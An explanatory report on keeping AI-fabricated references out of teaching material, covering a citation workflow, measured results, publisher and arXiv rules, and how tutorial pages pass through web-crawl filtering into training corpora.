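An author who uses AI can prevent nearly all fabricated references by collecting the sources before the model starts writing and using ordinary software to write the references. A person still has to check that the sources support the text. Researchers have measured this method on research papers and question answering, so the gains for courses and textbooks may differ.

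### The working order

| Step | What it prevents | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect the sources, read them and save a record of each | Citations of works that nobody on the team has opened | Weak, outdated or retracted sources |
| 2. Let the model cite only by an identifier from the list | Invented titles, authors and page numbers | Works that the model names in ordinary prose |
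| 3. Have software replace each identifier with the stored record | Copying errors | Errors in the stored record |
| 4. Reject any identifier that is not on the list | Invented and mistyped identifiers | A valid identifier on the wrong sentence |
| 5. Compare each cited sentence with its source | Unsupported citations | Misreadings by the person who checks |
| 6. Log who checked what, and when | Sentences that everyone assumed somebody else had checked | Careless checks |

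Suppose a team is writing a lesson on document search that cites the 1975 article by Salton, Wong and Yang. The team saves the article's record under an identifier such as `salton-k7f2`, along with the passages it expects to use. The model receives those passages and writes a sentence ending in `{salton-k7f2}`. A program looks up the identifier and prints the full reference. If the model writes an identifier the team never saved, such as `{okonjo-p4x9}`, the lookup fails and the program rejects the draft.

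A miscopied citation is easier to catch when each source has a long, random identifier instead of a plain number. *GRASP* (2026), a system that drafts related-work sections for research papers, can have the model cite sources by number, which software then replaces with an author and year. If the list has 40 sources and the model writes 21 instead of 12, the number is still valid, so the software inserts the wrong source. A mistake in a longer identifier with random characters would almost certainly make the lookup fail.

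In the design Tay describes for academic search tools, the model tries again after a failed check. On the second attempt, it may replace the invented identifier with a real but irrelevant one. The instructions should therefore allow the model to leave a sentence uncited or delete it.

The program checks only identifiers, and a model can still write "Okonjo and Reyle showed" without giving an identifier. Searching the draft for years, DOIs, web addresses and "et al." will find many of these mentions. Package names need checking too, so the team can list the packages it has installed and tested, and have the program reject any install command that names any other package.

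A model can also put a valid identifier on the wrong sentence. Tay gives the example of a passage that cites one retrieved paper for reasoning that came from another. This probably happens more often when the model has seen only titles and abstracts, because it has to fill in the rest from memory.

Each time someone checks a sentence against its source, they should record in the log the source's identifier, the sentence, the supporting passage, their name and the date. A rewritten sentence needs a new check. If a journal retracts a source, the log also makes it quicker to find the lessons that use it.

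### Adding references afterwards

An author could instead write the text first and then ask a model for references. The model will then search for works that agree with the claims already written and may pass over a better study that disagrees. A claim with no good source is also likely to stay in the text with a weak source attached.

However, one comparison slightly favours adding citations afterwards. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared methods that cite while writing with methods that add citations to a finished draft. Two annotators from a university library judged samples of the answers. They found adequate support for every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing. They also found citations that were invented or came from outside the reference collection in 37% of the first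 group and 41% of the second.

These differences are weak evidence about timing because the two groups used different methods, almost all of which ran on one small 8-billion-parameter model. The annotators also did not check whether answers ignored contrary evidence, which is the main risk of choosing sources to fit a text.

Access to documents mattered far more than when the model added its citations. On a set of factual claims, a model that cited while writing had a citation score of 27% without retrieval and 77% with it. In the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 58% of the published methods that draw on outside documents retrieve them before writing, and 18% look for evidence afterwards.

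Searching afterwards is still a good way to test a claim, provided that the author will change the claim if the evidence disagrees.

### Measured gains

The closest test of the working order is by Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and produce a full reference for each. It worked in three ways:

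- It searched only the web.
- It searched the computing index DBLP and wrote out the reference itself.
- It searched DBLP and passed the chosen paper's identifier to a program, which saved the record without showing it to the model.

| Result (average of three runs) | Web search | DBLP, model writes the reference | DBLP, program saves the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in all main fields | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
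| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Missing details or authors | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, changing "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". Giving the model access to DBLP eliminated these errors, but it still left out DOIs, volumes or page numbers when it wrote out the references. Saving the DBLP record directly, instead of having the model write it out, prevented these omissions too.

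Neither use of DBLP did much to prevent citations of the wrong paper, because some descriptions fitted several works. An author who follows the working order avoids this problem by choosing the sources. Szeider also took all 104 papers from DBLP, so the database was certain to contain them. A course that cites manuals and blog posts would gain less from such a database, and its authors would have to enter many records themselves.

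*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested a similar remedy on its 931 papers. The study introduced clibib, a program that fetches the stored record for a DOI or other identifier. In a two-stage version, the model wrote a reference using web search, then revised it to match the record clibib fetched. The share of references correct in every field rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the share of correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5%. The revision introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct.

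In a single-stage version, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 called clibib themselves while searching. Their accuracy across all fields rose only from 80.9% to 85.3%, and they introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been correct.

The study concludes that searching and revising work better as separate stages, but the comparison was uneven. The two-stage lookup started from the paper's known web address or DOI, while the model in the single-stage version had to find these itself. The study also used clibib to build much of its answer key, which favours any method that copies clibib's records. The gain is probably real, but it may be smaller for an author who starts without the right identifier.

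Some errors remained even with the two-stage method. In 14 cases, the model had originally given the details of a different paper, and the revision fully corrected only two. Clibib is also no help when it finds no record, which happened in 18.2% of the single-stage lookups for AI papers. Many of those lookups were probably for preprints and workshop papers without DOIs.

### Checking time for 200 references

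Naser measured a median of 1.2 seconds per reference for automatic lookups, or about four minutes for 200. People need much longer. The estimate below uses assumed, not measured, times for a course with 200 references, 80 of them to manuals, web pages and software packages. It assumes that each source supports one sentence and excludes the time needed to read the sources.

| Task | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
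|---|---|---|---|
| Import a record from a database | 120 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Enter a record by hand and save a copy of the page | 80 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Compare a sentence with the marked passage | 200 | 6 | 20.0 |
| Rewrite a sentence or find a better source | 20 | 20 | 6.7 |

The total is about 35 hours, or 11 minutes per reference. If nobody marked the relevant passages while reading, each comparison might take 15 minutes, raising the total to about 65 hours.

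Repairing a course a model wrote from memory would probably take longer. Suppose a third of its references were fabricated, close to the rate Topaz, Zhang and colleagues found for models released in 2026. Investigating and replacing 67 references at 45 minutes each would take about 50 hours, and somebody would still have to compare all 200 sentences with their sources.

A team without that much time could cite fewer works. It could also check every claim that matters to the lesson and a random sample of the rest.

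### What publishers and platforms require

Springer Nature announced in 2026 that it would publish notices of concern for books. These notices can warn readers of a possible problem before an investigation ends. Retraction Watch reports that the publisher also rejects new submissions from certain people and projects while it investigates them.

Book publishers have usually asked a reviewer to read only the proposal and one chapter, so the reviewer can easily miss fabricated references. Outsiders examined eight chapters of Springer Nature's guide to AI ethics and found serious problems in two. A reviewer who read one of those eight at random would have had a one-in-four chance of seeing a bad chapter.

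Svetlana Kleiner, a research integrity adviser at Springer Nature, told Retraction Watch that the company is "moving away from systems based on trust". The company was still considering how to change its review process. Stephanie Kinnan, a council member of the Committee on Publication Ethics, expects that publishers will have to review each chapter much as they review journal articles, which will take more work.

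In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, said that authors face a one-year ban from arXiv if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Such evidence includes hallucinated references and chatbot remarks left in the text. The Next Web reports that a section chair must confirm each penalty and that authors can appeal.

Accounts differ on what happens after the ban. According to Research Information, Dietterich said that an author can then submit a paper to arXiv only after a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requirement depends on the reason for the suspension and typically ends after three peer-reviewed submissions. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, unless somebody listed them without their consent.

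Large AI conferences also have rules, but they don't agree on what a hallucinated reference is. Kim and colleagues compare three of them:

- ICML 2026 counts a reference only if no document has a title anywhere near it, so a real paper with the wrong authors does not count.
- ICLR 2026 also includes references with "egregiously incorrect" details.
- ACL 2026 can reject a paper without review for hallucinated references, but does not define them.

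An organisation that wants to penalise course authors should settle the definition first.

Most teaching material falls outside all of these rules. An author who uses a course platform should read its current terms on AI-written content and accuracy. A company or university that commissions courses can require the source list and the checking log in its contracts.

It is too early to know whether the penalties reduce fabricated references, because the large audits of published papers stop in 2025 or early 2026, before arXiv announced its ban. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv may be unable to enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). arXiv relies on a detection program and on complaints from readers. Sigurðsson says that such tools don't stay useful for long, because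 AI models change and authors react to arXiv's measures.

The number of papers adds to the difficulty. arXiv received about 42,000 in October 2026 despite a new limit on submissions per author (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). The papers in the audit by Zhao and colleagues averaged about 44 references each. At that rate, arXiv would have to check nearly 1.9 million references a month, and a checker that wrongly flagged 1% of real ones would raise almost 19,000 false alarms. The ban could still deter some authors, since losing access to arXiv for a year is a serious penalty even if the chance of being caught is low.

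### Correcting a published course

Someone who finds an apparently fabricated reference in a published course should first check whether it refers to a real work, because the reference may be corrupted rather than fabricated. If the real work supports the sentence that cites it, the author only needs to correct the details. A similar title does not prove that a work was the intended source, so somebody has to read the work before citing it.

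If no such work exists, the author has to remove the reference and re-examine the claim, looking for evidence on both sides and then citing it, qualifying the claim or deleting the claim. Exercises, quiz answers and later lessons may depend on the same claim. Deleting only the reference leaves the claim unchecked, though authors may be tempted to do this, especially if the error seems minor. Jessica argues that people who treat hallucinated references as harmless signal that they tolerate invented evidence and encourage authors to keep taking chances.

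The author should also check the other references, because fabricated ones tend to occur together.

A dated notice lets earlier readers know what has changed. For the invented lesson on document search, it could be as short as this:

> We corrected Lesson 3 on 1 December 2026. It cited "Arrows First" by Okonjo and Reyle, an article that does not exist. We removed the citation and the claim that beginners learn vector search fastest by drawing arrows, for which we found no evidence. We also replaced quiz question 4.

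Naming the fabricated work in the notice can help people who look it up later. In Tay's test of ChatGPT, the paid version sometimes recognised that the paper did not exist because it found a social media post exposing it. The name should appear only in a sentence that says the work does not exist. In the reference list, a person or program could mistake it for a real source.

The author should then contact anyone known to have copied, translated or taught from the text, and any real researchers whom the reference falsely credited. In March 2026, the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to researchers whom an article had falsely cited, to apologise and tell them that the article had been retracted. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the article had falsely cited six scholars. One of them, Sarah Richardson of Harvard University, praised the editor for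 taking this extra step and suspects that most hallucinated citations never come to light.

### Why uncorrected copies remain

A correction changes only the copies the author controls. Downloaded PDFs, printed books and lessons that teachers uploaded to their own sites stay unchanged. A fork, which is a separate copy of a code or text repository, gets the correction only if its owner adds it. Even the original repository normally keeps the old version in its history.

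Archived crawls also keep the old text after a page is corrected. Common Crawl publishes its crawls as dated collections, so the corrected page can appear only in later ones. Anyone who builds a corpus from an earlier crawl will still get the fabricated reference.

Some platforms keep faulty versions to preserve the record. arXiv treats papers as permanent once they are announced. It can mark a paper as withdrawn or add a comment about the problem, but it considers removal only if the submitter had no legal right to submit the paper.

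A fabricated reference can also outlast the text it first appeared in if other works have cited it. Google Scholar creates entries for some of these references, and Tay warns that the entries can spread to library systems and reference managers. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not appear to create such entries.

Authors can reduce the number of uncorrected copies by giving a course a permanent address and a version number, and asking other sites to link to it instead of copying it.

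## How teaching pages reach web crawls and training sets

A tutorial with a fabricated reference can reach a language model's training data if a crawler captures the page and the page passes several rounds of automatic filtering. Some pipelines delete links, certain kinds of line or whole bibliographies, so the reference list is often less intact than the rest of the page. A sentence in the body text, such as "Okonjo and Reyle showed that beginners learn fastest by drawing arrows", usually remains if the page is kept.

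The papers on these pipelines cover web pages in general, not teaching material specifically. They document the filtering rules in detail, but none measures how many reference lists remain after filtering. Most of the claims below about reference lists are therefore inferences from those rules.

Suppose the invented lesson on document search goes online in 2026. It is 2,000 words long and includes the command `pip install arrowsearch-lessons` and a sentence crediting Okonjo and Reyle. Its "References" section lists their nonexistent article, with a web link at the end of the entry.

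### Capture by the crawl

Common Crawl published 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, or about nine a year. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical crawl takes about 13 days and the average one holds 2.7 billion page captures. Each capture stores the page's full HTML, so any reference list on the page is still complete at this stage, including its links.

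A web crawler can't reach pages behind a login, inside an app or on a site that blocks it, so it probably misses most paid courses and captures free tutorials far more often.

The best-documented corpora are too old to contain a page from 2026. C4, for example, comes from an April 2019 crawl. The stages below describe what would happen to the lesson if a developer applied the rules used to build these corpora to a current crawl.

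Some pipelines exclude pages by web address before processing their text. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, leaves out GitHub, Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and arXiv. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) explains that other developers may want to add these sites from separate collections. A lesson stored on GitHub would be missing from RefinedWeb but could still reach a model through a collection of GitHub files.

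### Text extraction

Next, a program has to separate the lesson's text from the page's menus, adverts and code. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page that keeps a lot of menu text, so it probably keeps reference lists too. The open corpora C4, RedPajama and Dolma start from that version.

Newer corpora usually run their own extractor on the HTML. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three common ones: trafilatura (used for FineWeb and RefinedWeb), resiliparse (DCLM) and jusText (Nemotron-CC).

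jusText is the extractor most likely to drop a reference list. It cuts a page into blocks and classifies each one by its length, share of links and number of very common words, such as "the" and "of". A reference is short, often contains a link and has few common words, so it looks much like a menu. Trafilatura is more likely to keep the list because it is designed to preserve lists, tables and comments.

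Li and colleagues ran the output of all three extractors through the same filters. Of the pages that passed, 61% passed with only one of the extractors. Whether a corpus contains a particular lesson can therefore depend on the choice of extractor, which has nothing to do with the lesson's quality.

They also looked closely at tables and code, but not at reference lists. They found that jusText generally removes tables. Models trained on pages with code also wrote worse programs when jusText had extracted the pages than when the other extractors had. This suggests that jusText damages code too, so the lesson's install command might not survive.

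RefinedWeb deletes every web address from the extracted text. The entry for Okonjo and Reyle would keep its authors, title and journal but lose its link. Anyone checking the corpus for fabricated references would have to search by title.

### Language, length and line rules

FineWeb keeps a page as English if a language classifier gives it a score of at least 0.65. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of crawled documents pass, and describes a corpus in other languages built from the remaining 60%. The classifier scores the whole page, so a reference list has little effect on the score of a lesson written in English.

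C4 has the strictest rules for individual lines. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, kept a line only if it had at least three words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. The rule has odd effects on the lesson:

- The sentence crediting Okonjo and Reyle survives.
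- Their entry in the reference list disappears because it ends in a link. It would have survived if it had ended in a full stop.
- The install command disappears because it has no punctuation at the end.

Raffel and colleagues also discarded every page that contained a curly bracket, to remove stray code. Many programming lessons contain one, so a single line of Python containing a curly bracket could remove a whole lesson. The C4 filters also delete every line containing the word "JavaScript", to remove browser warnings, so a JavaScript lesson would lose every line that named the language.

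In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested C4's rules and rejected the one requiring lines to end in punctuation, which removed about 30% of the text. They kept the curly-bracket rule, and FineWeb's documentation warns that the corpus probably contains little code. They also added rules for whole pages, including one that drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. If the lesson had 60 lines of ordinary prose and 40 references ending in links, 60% of its lines would end in punctuation, and the page would pass with its reference list intact. A page containing only such references would fail.

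RefinedWeb filters individual lines to remove menus and counters such as "3 likes". These rules leave ordinary references in place but remove the heading "References", because they delete any line with only one word. The entries would then follow the lesson's last paragraph with nothing to mark them as a list. RefinedWeb also drops the whole page if the flagged lines contain more than 5% of the page's words.

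The table gives the likely result for a reference in each corpus, assuming the rest of the page survives and no other page contains the same text.

| Corpus | Reference ending in a full stop | Reference ending in a link |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Kept | Deleted |
| RefinedWeb | Probably kept | Probably kept, without the link |
| FineWeb | Probably kept | Probably kept |
| Nemotron-CC | Probably deleted | Probably deleted |
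| RedPajama-V2 | Probably kept | Probably kept |

RedPajama-V2 keeps the most text because it is largely unfiltered. Weber, Fu and colleagues (*RedPajama*, 2024) released the text with 46 quality measures so that developers could choose their own filters.

### Duplicate removal

Tutorials are often copied from site to site, and most pipelines try to remove the copies. FineWeb uses a method called MinHash, which compares the five-word sequences in each pair of pages. The program computes 112 numerical fingerprints per page and sorts them into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If *s* is the share of sequences that the pages have in common, the probability of a match is

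1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

This is 77% for pages that share three quarters of their sequences, and almost 99% for pages that share 85%.

Suppose a teacher has copied the lesson to another site, and the original author then deletes a 20-word sentence about Okonjo and Reyle. The two versions still share about 98.6% of their sequences, so the program is almost certain to treat them as duplicates. It keeps one page at random from each group of duplicates, so the uncorrected copy is as likely to survive as the corrected original. If there are several uncorrected copies, the program will probably keep one of those.

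FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl. Penedo and colleagues first tried removing them across all crawls, but this deleted up to 90% of the oldest crawls, and the text that remained had more adverts and keyword lists than the text that was deleted. The lesson could therefore enter a corpus like FineWeb once for every crawl that captured it, or up to about nine times a year. If the lesson were corrected between two of those crawls, the corpus would contain both versions.

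RefinedWeb is much stricter. It drops addresses that an earlier crawl has already supplied, and it deletes every copy, including the first, of any passage of at least 50 tokens that appears word for word in more than one place. A single reference may be too short to trigger this rule, but several references copied together would usually be long enough. A fabricated reference that spread as part of a copied list could therefore disappear from RefinedWeb completely, while one that appeared on a single page would stay.

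### Quality scoring

In the next stage, dataset builders deliberately favour teaching material. Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus of educational pages, by having Meta's Llama 3 score 460,000 FineWeb pages for educational value, from 0 to 5. They then trained a less compute-intensive classifier to imitate those scores and kept the pages it scored 3 or higher.

Under the scoring instructions, a three-point page may resemble a basic tutorial or the introduction to a textbook, and a four-point page may resemble a textbook chapter with exercises and solutions. No points depend on whether the page is accurate or its sources exist, so a well-organised lesson would score the same with a fabricated reference as with a real one.

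In the instructions, Penedo and colleagues also asked for material suitable for schoolchildren, to stop the model from favouring highly technical pages. This might count against an advanced programming course, but a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted arXiv papers and program code better than one trained on FineWeb, so a good deal of technical writing evidently passes the filter.

FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens and FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion, so a page that passes the classifier makes up more than 11 times as large a share of FineWeb-Edu as of FineWeb.

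Other classifiers select for different qualities. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained one to recognise pages that Wikipedia articles cite and discarded the pages it didn't recognise. RedPajama's first version followed this approach. Such a classifier learns what cited pages look like, so it too can pass a page whose own citations are false.

### Mixing

Finally, developers combine the filtered web pages with other collections and decide how often to sample each one during training. Touvron and colleagues took 67% of LLaMA's training text from their own selection of Common Crawl pages and 15% from C4. GitHub, Wikipedia and books supplied 4.5% each, arXiv 2.5% and Stack Exchange 2%. Because C4 also comes from Common Crawl, the same web page could enter the mixture through both collections.

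The largest LLaMA models were trained on most web pages about once, but on the books 2.2 times and Wikipedia 2.5 times on average. At these rates, a fabricated reference in a textbook would have about twice as many chances to influence the model as one in an online tutorial. Either would be a tiny part of the training data, since even a whole 3,000-token lesson is about two billionths of LLaMA's 1.4 trillion tokens.

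### Bibliographies of research papers

Developers often handle the bibliographies of research papers separately from the rest of the text. Touvron and colleagues removed the bibliography from every arXiv paper in LLaMA's training data, along with everything before the first section. Weber and colleagues did the same for RedPajama-V1, a reconstruction of that data. Dolma later reused RedPajama's arXiv collection, so its arXiv papers lack those parts too.

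A common argument is that fabricated references spread through a feedback loop, in which models are trained on papers that contain them. Zhao and colleagues warn of this loop but don't trace it. Their concern is that developers often train models on the same open-access papers that the audit covered. The argument is weaker where developers follow LLaMA's recipe, because those models aren't trained on the arXiv reference lists in which the fabricated references appeared.

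However, removing the bibliography leaves other traces of a reference. The paper's text may still name the cited authors and describe their supposed finding. ArXiv papers are mostly stored as LaTeX source code, in which a citation is a command that often contains an author's name and a year, such as `\cite{okonjo2021arrows}`. Neither Touvron and colleagues nor Weber and colleagues mention deleting these commands. The same paper may also be on an ordinary web page, where the arXiv rule doesn't apply.

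Some textbooks lose their reference lists too. In *Data Darwinism*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 900 billion tokens from scientific books and papers. They cleaned the text with a language model that was instructed to remove reference lists completely.

None of the web corpora described above has a rule aimed at reference lists. Rules about links, punctuation and repetition determine whether the lists are kept.

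### How much of the crawl is AI text

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl contained text that a language model had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of main text from the 71 crawls since 2019. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

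| Pages, August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |
| On .com addresses | 29.5% |
| On .org addresses | 14.6% |
| On .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| On .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| In English only | 32.8% |
| With no English | 17.0% |

A site is central if many well-linked sites link to it. The most central group includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard. The least central group is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. University course pages are therefore much less likely to contain AI text than tutorials on small commercial sites.

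The study corrected for its detectors' errors. Hardly any web pages contained AI text before 2022, so Visokay and colleagues treated nearly all flags on older pages as false alarms. The main detector, an open version of Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the older pages that were only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. They measured missed detections on collections of text known to come from language models. The main detector caught roughly 73% of fully AI-written English text in collections it had not trained on, but only 36% of AI text in other languages.

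The uncertainty is probably greater than the published range of 22.9% to 24.4% implies. Most of the pages without English were in languages that none of the test collections covered. The study also used a second detector, Binoculars, on pages with English, but the fitted model suggests it did little better than chance on web pages, so the estimate depends mainly on one detector. The rapid growth is much more certain than the exact level.

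Visokay and colleagues did not separate tutorials from other pages or examine any references, so their 24% figure is not a rate of fabricated references. A hairdresser's page that cites nothing would count as AI text if its owner had used a chatbot to improve the grammar. Estimating the number of fabricated references in tutorials from this figure would require knowing how many of the AI pages are tutorials, how many references those tutorials contain and what share of the references are fabricated. Nobody has measured any of these.

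The share of AI text in a corpus can also differ from the share in the crawl. The study's figures imply a share of about 28% among pages that contain English, including mixed-language pages. Later filters may raise or lower that share before training.

### Teaching text written for training

Teaching text can also enter a corpus without being published as a lesson, because developers now have models write it for training. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite web pages as tutorials, question-and-answer lists, tables and maths problems. They then trained new models on equal parts rewritten and original text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. All four formats scored higher than DCLM, the best ordinary web corpus in the comparison, with tutorials at 14.3 out of 100 and DCLM at 13.8.

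Niklaus and colleagues used the results to produce FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens. They report that the developers of Nemotron-CC worked on a larger scale, rephrasing two trillion tokens.

Qin and colleagues did something similar with books and papers. After the cleaning stage, a second model filled in missing steps of reasoning, explained technical terms and added analogies. They also planned a stage in which a program would look up the works a text cites and link to them, but they did not build it.

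These methods could add fabricated references in several ways:

- A model that rewrites a page may copy a fabricated reference from it. If a developer rewrites the page in all four formats, the reference could appear in four texts whose wording differs enough to escape duplicate removal.
- A model may add a reference that the original page did not contain, especially when it expands an explanation.
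- Some instructions ask a model to continue a page in the same style. If the page ends with a reference list, the natural continuation is more references, which the model would have to write from memory.

Niklaus and colleagues found that models with one billion parameters were generally as useful for rewriting as models with 27 billion, which gives developers a reason to use small ones. Small models did worst at supplying biomedical references from memory, but rewriting is probably much safer because the model's input includes the page.

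No one appears to have checked the citations in any of these datasets. Both teams judged their text by the benchmark scores of models trained on it, and a fabricated reference would hardly affect those scores. FinePhrase would be fairly easy to check because its instructions and software are public. An auditor could use them to rewrite a few thousand web pages that contain references, then compare the references before and after. Any new reference must have come from the model, and the auditor could look it up.

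### Tracing a phrase

Anyone who wants to know whether a particular fabricated reference has entered a training set can follow these steps:

1. Choose a short string that is unlikely to occur by chance. "Arrows First: Teaching Vector Search" is better than the authors' names, which a page may give in several forms, or the link, which a pipeline may delete.
2. Look up the page's address in Common Crawl's index. The index lists captures by address, not by content, so the searcher has to know where the reference appeared. It gives the date of each capture and its position in the archive.
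3. Download the capture and confirm that the string is in it. The author may have added or removed the reference between crawls.
4. Search an open corpus for the exact string. Free tools such as infini-gram do this for several corpora, including C4 and RedPajama. They use a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so that a program can find a phrase without reading everything. RefinedWeb's developers used the same structure to find repeated passages.
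5. Find out which models trained on that corpus, and test whether they produce the string.

A match in step 4 proves that the corpus contains the phrase, but the surrounding text is needed to tell whether the phrase came from the page in question. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the page is absent, because the extractor may have split the title across two lines or the pipeline may have kept a copy with different punctuation.

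Step 5 is impossible for most leading models because their developers don't publish their training data. It works best for open models such as OLMo, whose developers have also released the training corpus.

The best-known attempt to trace a phrase involved the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy", which Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri described in *The Conversation* in April 2025. The term seems to have begun when software digitising two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. It later appeared in papers by Iranian researchers, probably through a translation error, since the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. By the time of the article, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the term.

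Researchers gave several models passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. The researchers concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source, because it was part of GPT-3's training data.

The case is good evidence that an error in a handful of documents can enter a model and reappear in its output years later, but weaker evidence of how the error got there. OpenAI has not released GPT-3's training data, so nobody outside the company can search it for the term. GPT-3 is also far larger than GPT-2 and can memorise more, so the difference between them may not come from Common Crawl.

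It also shows little about fabricated references in tutorials. The term came from scanning and translation errors in research papers rather than from a language model, and it is not a reference. The prompts were passages from the papers where the error first arose, so the test shows that models can complete those passages wrongly, but not how often they use the term elsewhere.

No published work seems to have traced a fabricated reference through every stage, from a teaching page to a crawl, a corpus and a model's output. When ChatGPT vouched for a nonexistent paper in Tay's test, it relied on a web search, so the reference need not have been in its training data.

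The made-up article in Elsevier's formatting guide might be the easiest phantom reference to trace first. It is old enough to appear in the open corpora, and people almost certainly wrote any copies there from before 2020. A researcher could count its appearances in a corpus such as Dolma, then ask the OLMo models trained on that corpus for sources on scientific writing.

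## Filtering and labelling text before training

A developer can try to keep fabricated references out of a corpus by selecting pages by date, authorship or quality, or by checking the references themselves. Only checking the references shows whether the cited works exist. The other methods remove some fabricated references by accident, along with a lot of good text.

The evidence comes from general web pages, program code and small training experiments. None of it measures how many fabricated references a filter removes from teaching material.

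| Choice | What it removes | What it loses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only text from before 2023 | Nearly all text by language models | Everything newer, including current software documentation | Almost no computing |
| Remove pages flagged as AI-written | Most AI-written pages in English | AI-written pages with sound references, and some human writing | A detector run on every page |
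| Keep pages with high quality scores | Pages that look uninformative | Useful pages whose style or subject scores badly | A small classifier run on every page |
| Check references directly | Pages with references that match no record | Pages that cite real works missing from the databases | Several lookups per reference |
| Exclude retracted works | Works that a publisher has withdrawn | Very little | A comparison with a list |
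| Keep everything and label its origin | Nothing | Nothing | Storage, and care to keep the labels attached |

### Keeping only text from before 2023

ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so a corpus that ends then contains very little text by language models. Old crawls make this cutoff easy to apply, because every page was written before Common Crawl captured it. DCLM-Pool, for example, holds every Common Crawl release up to December 2022. Developers can also combine smaller collections. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes an index of about 600 billion tokens from 14 sources, including research papers, news, fiction and Reddit posts, with the same cutoff wherever the sources allowed it.

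Newer crawls also contain plenty of old text. *Dated Data* (2024) found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama were versions from before 2023, although the corpus also included a newer copy of Wikipedia. Old pages are difficult to pick out of a recent crawl because most web pages have no reliable date of writing. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) used the date when the Internet Archive first indexed each address, but the Archive had indexed only about 65% of the addresses in C4, some of them months late. An old address can also hold new text if the owner has rewritten the page.

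Later text can get past a cutoff in other ways. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still wrote "Digitized by Google", a phrase that scanning had added to the books. A cutoff also doesn't remove phantom references that predate it, such as the made-up article in Elsevier's formatting guide.

How much worse a model predicts text from after its training cutoff depends on the subject. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on successive monthly crawls from 2013 to 2024 and tested them on text from different periods. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, relative to that of a model trained on all the crawls. With their simplest training method, relative perplexity was about 19% higher for PyTorch documentation and about 10% higher for Stack Overflow answers when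 the text came from after a model's cutoff rather than from around it. There was no such increase for mathematics answers or for the documentation of NumPy, a much older library than PyTorch.

A cutoff is therefore much less of a problem for a corpus of mathematics lessons than for one about new software. It might even encourage fabrication about new software, since a model that has seen no recent works can only guess if asked to cite some from memory.

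### Removing pages flagged as AI-written

Suppose a developer has one million pages and runs an AI-text detector on all of them. The share of AI-written pages below is 24%, close to the estimate for Common Crawl in August 2026. The other values are assumptions:

- 2% of the AI-written pages contain a fabricated reference.
- 0.1% of the other pages contain one.
- The detector flags 90% of AI-written pages and passes 98% of the others.

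| | AI-written | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 240,000 | 760,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Pages with a fabricated reference | 4,800 | 760 | 5,560 |
| Pages removed | 216,000 | 15,200 | 231,200 |
| Affected pages removed | 4,320 | 15 | 4,335 |

The filter removes 78% of the affected pages, but it also removes 52 unaffected pages for each affected one. The share of affected pages falls from 0.56% to 0.16%.

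A better detector would hardly improve this ratio. Even a perfect one would have to remove 240,000 AI-written pages to catch the 4,800 that contain a fabricated reference. The filter makes sense mainly for developers who have other reasons to exclude AI text.

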